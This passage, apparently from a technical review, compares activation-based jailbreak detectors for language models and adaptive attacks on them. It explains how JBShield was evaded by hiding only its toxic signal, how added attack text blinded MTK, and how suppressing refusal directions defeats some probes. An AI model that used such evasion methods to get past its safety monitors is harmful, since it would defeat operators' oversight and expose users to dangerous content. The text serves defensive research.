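where z_t is the probe's smoothed score at that position and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With scores of −2, 0 and 3, the weights are 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.6%. The probe can treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost, provided that it recognises the harmful part. In a harmless conversation the same rule puts most of the penalty on the most alarming position. This suits a system in which a single flag can stop the answer.

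Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a guard model made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, a probe of this kind needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a guard model with four billion weights needs about eight billion operations. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the guard models did.

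In the final system, about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the Haiku guard. The system then combines the raw scores of the two detectors:

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_guard

If the probe gives 2 and the guard gives −3, the result is −0.25, so the guard's score can outweigh that of a moderately confident probe. During December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, without enforcing its decisions. The 0.05% flag rate comes from this deployment.

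The probe accounts for little of the drop in refusals from the first published system's 0.38%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that system for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and two later versions without a probe refused 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final system. The probe mainly reduced the amount of computation. The final system needs 3.5% as much as the rebuilt first system, compared with 28% for the two-stage version without a probe.

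In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious gap in the final system. They found no universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets the system to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. This is the lowest rate of gaps among the four systems, but it is based on one gap. The same number of attempts would have revealed 1.7 gaps on average at the rate found for the two-stage version without a probe, and 3.7 at the first system's rate. The results therefore give more support to the claim that the final system, which needs much less compute, is about as robust as its predecessors than to the claim that it is more robust.

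Failure to find a universal jailbreak is also limited evidence. Participants in the reward programme had found none in the two-stage version without a probe either, but experts outside the programme did find some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### PGuard scores the answer as it grows

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PGuard*, describe a detector from Alibaba that attaches to frozen Qwen models, the company's own. It reads the residual stream at three layers and combines the readings for each token:

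x = Σ gᵢhᵢ, with gᵢ = exp(w·hᵢ) / Σ exp(w·hₖ)

The vector hᵢ is the token's activation at layer i, and w is a learned vector. The formula works like an attention probe applied across layers instead of tokens. Although the paper calls this step a gate, it affects only the detector's input, not the model's next-token probabilities.

The simplest version of PGuard classifies each token from x alone. The second version also keeps running averages of earlier activations:

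m_t = αh_t + (1 − α)m_{t−1}

A larger α gives recent tokens more weight in the average. A token's influence halves in about 7 tokens when α = 0.1 and in about 69 when α = 0.01. PGuard keeps several averages of different lengths and combines them with the current token through a small attention step. The third version uses a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size summary from token to token. None of these versions needs to store every earlier token of the answer.

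On six collections of user prompts, the two versions with memory averaged an F1 of 0.836 with Qwen3.5 9B, against 0.834 for the best separate guard model and 0.791 for the best earlier detector that reads a model's internals. Memory helped more with judging answers, where F1 rose from 0.795 without it to 0.833 with running averages and 0.860 with the recurrent network. The best guard model for answers scored 0.881.

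PGuard slowed the output of a model with 122 billion weights by between 0.8% and 2.3%. To keep the slowdown this small, Lin and colleagues update the memory at every token but can compute a risk score only at every tenth. They also arranged the work so that the main model rarely has to wait for the detector. Of the harmful answers that PGuard caught, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text, early enough to stop most of the answer.

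False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Depending on the version, PGuard flagged 7% to 10% of user prompts from WildChat and less than 1% of the simple instructions in Alpaca, two public collections that Lin and colleagues treat as harmless. Some of the WildChat prompts probably deserve a flag, because PGuard covers 29 kinds of risk, from insults to bad investment advice, while Anthropic's probe looks only for help with weapons of mass destruction. But a service that blocked 7% of its users' prompts would lose many users.

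A second stage can remove false alarms. When a guard model reviewed the Alpaca answers that PGuard had flagged, the share blocked fell from 0.215% to 0.056%. On a set of answers to jailbreaks, the guard raised the share of alarms that were correct from 95% to 100%, but the share of harmful answers caught remained at 86%. The guard receives only the answers PGuard flags, so it can't catch harmful answers that PGuard missed. The Anthropic and Google systems have the same limitation.

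All the jailbreaks in these tests were static. Lin and colleagues warn that an attack may leave too little trace in the layers they read, and mention elaborate role-play and fiction as possible examples.

### Reading several layers

A detector that reads one layer fails if an attack removes the signal there. Liu, He and colleagues address this with Sentinel, a detector described in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They train a small probe on the last token's vector in every layer, drop layers whose probes respond similarly, and combine the remaining probes into a single score. Sentinel reads the prompt once, before the model answers. It has fewer than five million weights and takes about 50 milliseconds.

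Liu and colleagues report that Sentinel stayed above 94% accuracy under white-box adaptive attacks, while ordinary moderation fell below 70%. As with the 2017 image detector, accuracy alone doesn't determine the false positive rate. If half the test prompts were harmless, Sentinel could have flagged anywhere from none to 12% of them.

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses which layers to read for each token of the answer, whereas Sentinel always reads the same ones. Each layer has a learned key, and a small attention network turns the text so far into a query. The detector reads only the layers whose keys best match the query, although the frozen model still runs all of them. It then tracks the evidence across layers and tokens. The added parts have about 16 million trainable weights.

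ADTGuard also uses labels for whole answers to learn where harm begins. At first, every token of a harmful answer has a target of 1. After each round of training, the targets move towards a profile based on the detector's own scores. If the scores at four tokens were 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, three quarters of the rise came at the third token, so the profile is 0, 0, 0.75 and 1. Individual tokens don't need labels, but if the early scores rise in the wrong place, the new targets will partly repeat the mistake. PGuard avoids this by training on labelled segments of each text, which are more expensive to produce.

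Wei and colleagues report that ADTGuard matched or beat the best existing detectors, measured mainly by F1. They trained a separate detector for each dataset, so these results provide little evidence of how a single detector would handle the mix of requests a real service receives.

### Why the false positive rate should come first

F1 depends on the share of test prompts that are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.92 for the harmful class if half the prompts are harmful, but only 0.03 if one in a thousand is.

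Another common measure, AUROC, doesn't have this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But AUROC counts all errors in ranking equally, wherever they occur, and two detectors with the same value can behave very differently:

- **Detector A** scores 2% of harmless prompts above every harmful one and makes no other mistakes. Its AUROC is 0.98. With a threshold that allows 1% false positives, it catches nothing.
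- **Detector B** scores 2% of harmful prompts below every harmless one and makes no other mistakes. Its AUROC is also 0.98, but at 1% false positives it catches 98% of harmful prompts.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found differences of this kind in real detectors. He worked with 12 small models and used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find a direction in each model's activations that separates the two classes. Three ways of finding and using the direction gave similar AUROCs but caught quite different shares of harmful prompts at 1% false positives. A guard model with nine billion weights did much worse than its AUROC suggests:

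| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Direction optimised to rank harmful prompts higher | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference between the class averages | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle between activation and direction | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| Guard model | 0.94 | 30% |

The prompts were plain English requests without jailbreaks, so detection should have been easy. However, the harmful requests in one collection all ended with a full stop, while most of the harmless instructions did not, so a detector could have separated them almost perfectly by punctuation alone. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before testing. Carlini and Wagner found a similar flaw in the evaluation of an image detector, which had succeeded because of blank picture borders.

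Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high for a large service. Anthropic reached 0.05%, which is about five false alarms per 10,000 harmless prompts, so testing at that rate takes far more than the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest.

### Reading without changing the model

Because a probe leaves the model's computation unchanged, an operator can test it on real traffic before it affects any user, as Anthropic did. Most merged branches can't be tested this way, since turning one on changes the model's answers. An operator can also retrain a probe or switch it off without touching the model. PGuard has separate thresholds for each kind of risk, so a service could tolerate insults in fiction while strictly blocking malicious code.

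Replacing the model is harder. Lin and colleagues have to choose layers and train PGuard again for each new model, even within the same family. Llorente-Saguer tested reuse without retraining by applying the direction from a base model to the version trained to follow instructions. In three of four model families, AUROC fell by at most 0.01. In Gemma 3, it fell from 0.979 to 0.922, and the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate dropped from 75% to 18%. An operator who updates a model and checks only the AUROC could miss such a large drop in detection.

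A merged branch can push the model towards a refusal in its own words or towards a safer partial answer. A probe produces only a number, so a rule outside the model has to turn it into a response, such as blocking the request or stopping the answer. If the service shows text as the model writes it, the user may read part of a harmful answer before the probe flags it. A detector that scores every tenth token can add a delay of up to nine tokens through its schedule alone.

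The outside rule can also be more sophisticated. AISA uses its probes' score to adjust the probabilities of the next words, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar link between detector and output as future work. Lin and colleagues let the operator decide how to respond to an alarm, so their results measure how well PGuard detects harm but not how useful the model remains once a service acts on the alarms.

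## Internal detectors against attackers who know of them

A detector's designers have little incentive to find the attack that ruins their results, so independent tests matter more. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve published defences. Bailey and colleagues had shown in December 2024 that attackers can evade detectors that read activations. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (May 2026) found that redirecting attention can weaken safety behaviour that depends on it. In the case of JBShield, outsiders broke the detector, proposed a replacement and then attacked the replacement too.

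### Two concepts and one rule

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built the detector in *JBShield* from two directions in a model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. One direction, the "toxic concept", separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other, the "jailbreak concept", separates jailbreaks from harmful requests asked plainly. To find each direction, they took 30 pairs of prompts, subtracted one prompt's last-token vector from the other's in each pair, and kept the single direction that best accounts for the differences. For each concept, they used the layer where the two groups of prompts differ most in direction.

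For a new prompt x, JBShield computes two scores:

s_toxic = cos(h(x) − m_harmless, v_toxic)

s_jailbreak = cos(h′(x) − m_harmful, v_jailbreak)

Here h(x) and h′(x) are the prompt's last-token vectors at the two layers, each m is the average vector of a group of known prompts, and each v is a concept's direction. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the toxic direction is (1, 0), a difference of (3, 1) scores 0.95 and a difference of (3, 9) scores 0.32. The toxic component is 3 in both cases, so a low score doesn't prove that the toxic signal is gone.

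JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. A plain harmful request should activate only the toxic concept, and the model is expected to refuse it without help. When JBShield flags a prompt, a second component strengthens the toxic concept in the hidden states and weakens the jailbreak concept, so that the model itself generates a safe answer.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tested JBShield on nine kinds of jailbreak and five models, and reported an average detection accuracy of 95% and an average F1 of 0.94. The full defence cut attack success from 61% to 2%. "Accuracy" here seems to mean the share of jailbreaks caught, because some rival detectors score zero on it. Half the test prompts were harmless, so a detector that never fired would score 50% on ordinary accuracy. If so, the two averages imply that JBShield flagged roughly 7% of harmless prompts.

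They also tried three attacks that accounted for both concepts. Their results table lists average success rates of 3.6%, 4.0% and 0.4%, but the text gives the first as 0.4%. None of these attacks succeeded on Llama 3 8B.

### How JBShield failed

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked the same Llama model with full knowledge of its weights and of the detector. Their attack produced finished prompts for 88 of 100 harmful requests. The detector flagged none of these prompts, and 47 drew a harmful answer. The paper reports this as 53.4%, the share of finished prompts, but the share of all requests is 47%.

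In all 88 prompts, JBShield still detected the jailbreak concept but not the toxic one. It flags a prompt only when it detects both, so an attacker needs to hide only one. With the second component switched on, 27 of the 88 prompts still succeeded. It is unclear why fewer succeeded, because the component is supposed to act only on flagged prompts.

Recalibrating the detector didn't help. Derya and Sunar rebuilt it with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind of prompt and ran the attack afresh each time. The attack's success rate against the detector ranged from 44% to 64% and did not fall steadily as the number of examples grew.

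### RTV checks several layers

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification or RTV, reads three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt. At each of these 15 places, it computes the cosine between the hidden state and that layer's refusal direction. The 15 numbers form a fingerprint f. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, Derya and Sunar calculated each group's average fingerprint μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and which of them rise and fall together. The distance between a new prompt and a group is

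d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

For a single reading, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the prompt and the average. For several readings, it also reflects unusual combinations of them. For example, if two readings have a correlation of 0.9, a prompt one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 1.0. A prompt one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second has a distance of 4.5, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

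RTV flags prompts that are far from both groups. It passes plain harmful requests on purpose and leaves the model to refuse them. Unlike JBShield, it needs no examples of jailbreaks. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that each detector caught on Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Attack designed against JBShield | about 0% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 91% | 96% |
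| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Average of five other kinds | 98% | 100% |

RTV fixed the known weakness but did worse against fluent jailbreaks such as PAIR's. It also flagged 7 of 100 simple harmless instructions. At a stricter threshold, with 1% false positives, it caught 81% of the prompts designed against JBShield.

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, calibration data and threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests. It took 13 times as many steps on average as the attack on JBShield, mainly because most attempts ran to the step limit. Successful attempts averaged 181 steps, less than five times the average for JBShield.

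The 7% figure may be much too low. The attack's printed formula appears to be inverted, so that the term meant to help it evade RTV does the opposite. In a pilot on 20 prompts, the attack did best when this term had the least weight, as would be expected from such an error. If the experiments used the formula as printed, they are weak evidence of what a competent attacker could achieve. All the experiments used the same model, and nobody outside the team has published an adaptive test of RTV.

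### MTK and an independent re-test

Other internal detectors have failed in similar ways. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests four of them, including the Hidden State Filter, against attackers with full knowledge of the model and the detector, and reports that such attacks bring detection close to zero. Against HiddenDetect, which compares hidden states with a refusal direction, 78% of attempts on Llama 2 7B and 90% on Vicuna 7B escaped detection and drew a harmful answer.

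Their own detector, MTK, keeps a bank of known harmless and harmful prompts. At every layer, it sorts the bank by closeness to the new prompt and computes the average rank of the k nearest harmless ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ

where mⱼ is the number of harmful prompts that are closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. With k = 3, r is 2 if the three closest prompts are all harmless. If two harmful prompts are closer still, the harmless ones rank third, fourth and fifth, and r is 4. MTK flags a prompt if r changes from layer to layer in a way that is unusual for harmless prompts. In an adaptive test by its designers, it still caught 85% of attacks on Vicuna 7B.

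A re-test by Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, makes that result look less solid. They used only published jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to the detector. With its threshold set for 5% false positives on curated instructions, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. When they reset the threshold to allow 1% false positives on real prompts, MTK caught between 13% and 37% of jailbreaks, averaged over twelve kinds. The best internal detector they tried, a linear probe on Llama 3, caught 42%. At such a threshold, many attackers would get past the detector without knowing it exists.

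### Does the model have to represent the harm?

The main argument for building detection into the model assumes that a model must represent a harmful request to answer it, and that an attacker can't hide this representation from a detector without also spoiling the answer.

A fair amount of evidence supports the first premise. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues translated the toxic concept in Mistral 7B into words, they got "caution" and "warning" both for plain harmful requests and for jailbreaks made with GCG and PAIR. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found an early pattern of activity that often persists when an attack has suppressed the final signs of a refusal. This agrees with what Yin and colleagues found in attention heads.

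But a detector needs the model to represent the harmfulness of a request, not just its content. For some jailbreaks, the words associated with JBShield's toxic concept have no clear connection with harm. They included "sure" and "sorry" for one attack and were mostly meaningless fragments for another.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also replaced the harmful request in each of 850 jailbreaks with a harmless one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. JBShield still detected the toxic concept in 81% of them on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, compared with 3% on Llama 2 7B. So in two of the five models, the supposed sign of harm was largely a reaction to the jailbreak's style.

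The re-test of MTK is more direct evidence against the first premise. Tehabsim and colleagues tested it on 850 different harmful requests, with and without text from a known attack. At a 5% false positive rate, MTK caught 94% of the plain requests on Llama 2 and 97% on Llama 3. With the attack text added, it caught 11% and under 1%. They reused this text without adjusting it to each request, so some of the prompts may not have worked as jailbreaks. Still, the added text clearly kept MTK from detecting most of the requests. A crude external filter for improbable text caught all the original jailbreaks of this kind on three of the four models, so the internal signal isn't always the easiest to detect.

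### Does blinding the detector spoil the answer?

The second premise depends on which part of the representation the detector reads. If a linear probe reads a direction v of length 1, any hidden state can be split into two parts:

h = (v·h)v + u

The probe responds only to the first part. In Llama 2 7B, the second part, u, has 4,095 dimensions in which to hold the content of the request. An attacker can't set the two parts at will, because the words of the prompt determine both. But the probe's reading can change without destroying the content, unless the model's answer also depends on the probe's direction.

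A refusal direction is a poor choice in this respect. Suppressing it makes the model answer, so the attacker's two aims, getting an answer and evading the detector, nearly coincide. This probably explains why HiddenDetect failed so badly. RTV reads refusal directions too, but Derya and Sunar argue that an attacker would struggle to suppress the refusal and match a harmless fingerprint at the same time. Their measurements don't really support this explanation. Harmless prompts lie at one end of the scale and harmful ones at the other, so suppressing a refusal should move a prompt towards the harmless end. If RTV is hard to fool, it is more likely because all 15 readings have to fit together.

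Some results suggest a conflict between evading detection and getting a harmful answer. About 95% of the attacks on RTV made the model comply, but at most 7% also escaped detection. All 88 finished prompts evaded JBShield, but 41 failed to get a harmful answer. LADE, the detector that uses a model's own signals, caught about half the prompts in an attack aimed at it.

A probe that reads the model while it answers might be harder to evade, since by then the model is writing the harmful content. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that on Llama, such a probe caught 65% of attacks adapted to it, and 30% succeeded. On Mistral, where the researchers had built the probe for one particular kind of attack, it caught none of the adapted attacks.

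Success rates may also include answers that are too poor to be useful to an attacker. In an audit by Tehabsim and colleagues, only 3 of 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful met a stricter standard of actionable harm. None of the attacks in that study targeted a detector, so the audit doesn't show that evasion makes answers worse. To test that, researchers would have to compare the usefulness of harmful answers to the same requests with and without evasion.

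The first premise therefore holds better for a request's content than for its harmfulness, and the second holds for some detectors and attacks but not all. An internal detector may make an attacker's work harder, but the argument doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Training on worst cases

One remedy is to train the detector on the cases it handles worst. In *STShield*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained a model to add one extra token after each answer, either "safe" or "harm". If the token is "harm", the software around the model replaces the answer with a refusal.

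The training combines 1,000 ordinary instructions with 100 harmful ones. For the harmful ones, an algorithm alters the vectors of the prompt's tokens to find changes that make the model comply and still label its answer "safe". The model then learns to label the answer correctly. Changing vectors is much faster than searching for words, and it can produce inputs that no text would, so the training covers cases that known jailbreaks don't.

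Against five automated attacks, the average success rate fell from 68% to 26% on Vicuna 13B and from 48% to 5% on Llama 2 7B. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. With GPT-4 as the judge, the average for Llama 2 fell from 22% to under 2%. The design gave no protection without the worst-case training in the two tests that checked this, and the model rejected everything when the ordinary instructions were left out.

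Wang and colleagues call the attacks adaptive, but they use standard methods and don't state that any of them targeted the safety token. They also assume that attackers have no access to the weights.

Results from a related defence give an idea of how much an attacker's knowledge of a defence might matter. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) uses simulated jailbreaks to train a correction to the model's activations. On Mistral 7B, the GCG attack succeeded 7.1% of the time when it did not account for the defence, 12.6% when it ran against the protected model and 15.5% when it also accounted for the correction.

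STShield adds little computation, about 0.02 seconds per answer. With it, Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.54 to 6.24, and Llama 2's fell from 6.26 to 6.08. The verdict comes after the last word of the answer, so a service has to hold back the whole answer until then or risk showing users harmful text.

Worst-case training also prepares a detector only for the kinds of change that the training algorithm finds. In image classifiers, hardened detectors were better than ordinary ones but weaker than their designers believed. Tramèr's theorem gives a reason to expect that hardening a detector has no large advantage over hardening the classifier itself.

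### More layers and replaceable detectors

Reading several layers takes little compute, but how much it helps is less clear. Against the attack designed for JBShield, RTV caught 97.6% of prompts with its best single layer and 100% with three. Another of the three layers, used alone, caught only 69%. Derya and Sunar did not attack a single-layer version of RTV directly, so their results don't show how much the extra layers contribute against an attacker who knows of them. Each layer also adds settings that the operator has to recalibrate whenever the model changes.

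Secrecy might deprive attackers of a fixed target, as might replacing the detector regularly. MTK would be easy to replace, since its behaviour depends on a bank of 1,600 reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues swapped 200 of the harmful prompts in the bank for examples of one kind of jailbreak and reset the threshold for 5% false positives. The table shows how this changed the share of attacks caught:

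| Model | That kind, before | That kind, after | Eleven other kinds, before | Eleven other kinds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 32% | 47% | 10% |

On three models, the new bank closed one gap and slightly widened others. On Mistral, it made everything worse, and random changes to the bank moved the detection rate for this jailbreak anywhere between 0% and 100%. Such a detector would be hard for both an attacker and its operator to predict, so the operator would have to test every new version on real traffic and many kinds of attack.

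*RLShield* changes only the threshold, which it sets separately for each prompt. This could help with unfamiliar attacks, but adjusting the threshold can't recover a signal that the attacker has removed.

Derya and Sunar defeated the recalibrated versions of JBShield by repeating the attack on each one. They don't report whether prompts made for one version also worked on the next, which matters more for a service that changes its detector every week. Tests on image classifiers showed that secrecy alone is a weak protection. Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from testing the defence.

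### Limits on attempts

Many attacks need repeated access to the target. According to a comparison by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, PAIR typically needs about 20 queries, AutoDAN about 200 and GCG about 2,000. A limit of 100 attempts would therefore stop GCG and AutoDAN but leave PAIR unaffected. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

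1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% for 20 attempts and over 99.9% for 1,000. Limiting the number of attempts is therefore most useful when the detector already stops nearly every attempt, and an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit.

An operator could instead suspend users who trigger too many alarms, but the false positive rate would have to be very low. Suppose a harmless user sends 1,000 prompts, false alarms are independent, and three alarms lead to suspension. At a false positive rate of 1%, the user is almost certain to be suspended. At 0.05%, the rate in Anthropic's test on real traffic, the chance is about 1.4%. Real false alarms aren't independent, though, because a toxicologist or security researcher would trigger far more of them than most people. Suspensions would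 therefore fall mainly on users with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects.

### When the weights are public

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer also controls the software around it. JBShield, RTV and MTK are separate pieces of code that read the model's activations, so the user can leave them out. STShield is part of the model's weights, but the model only outputs a label. The serving software does the blocking, so someone with the weights could presumably ignore the label and read the answer. Most merged branches are also easy to switch off. Safety training that leaves no separate part behind is harder to remove, but further training can undo much of it, as in the uncensored models used to test AISA.

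Secrecy and limits on attempts don't help against this attacker either. No one else has to approve the prompts, and the attacker can make as many attempts as the computer can run.

When a company offers an open model as an online service, customers can't remove the detector, but they can download the model and practise on their own copy, sending the service only finished prompts. Limiting attempts on the service then has little effect on the search for a jailbreak. The company can still keep the detector's weights, reference prompts and threshold private. Attackers then have to practise against a substitute detector, and some prompts that get past the substitute will fail on the real one.

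If the model's weights are private too, attackers have to search for jailbreaks by querying the service, where the operator can count attempts, watch for patterns and replace the detector. The success rates against JBShield and HiddenDetect come from attacks with much more access than this. They are still not an upper limit on the risk, because human experts may do better than these automated attacks.
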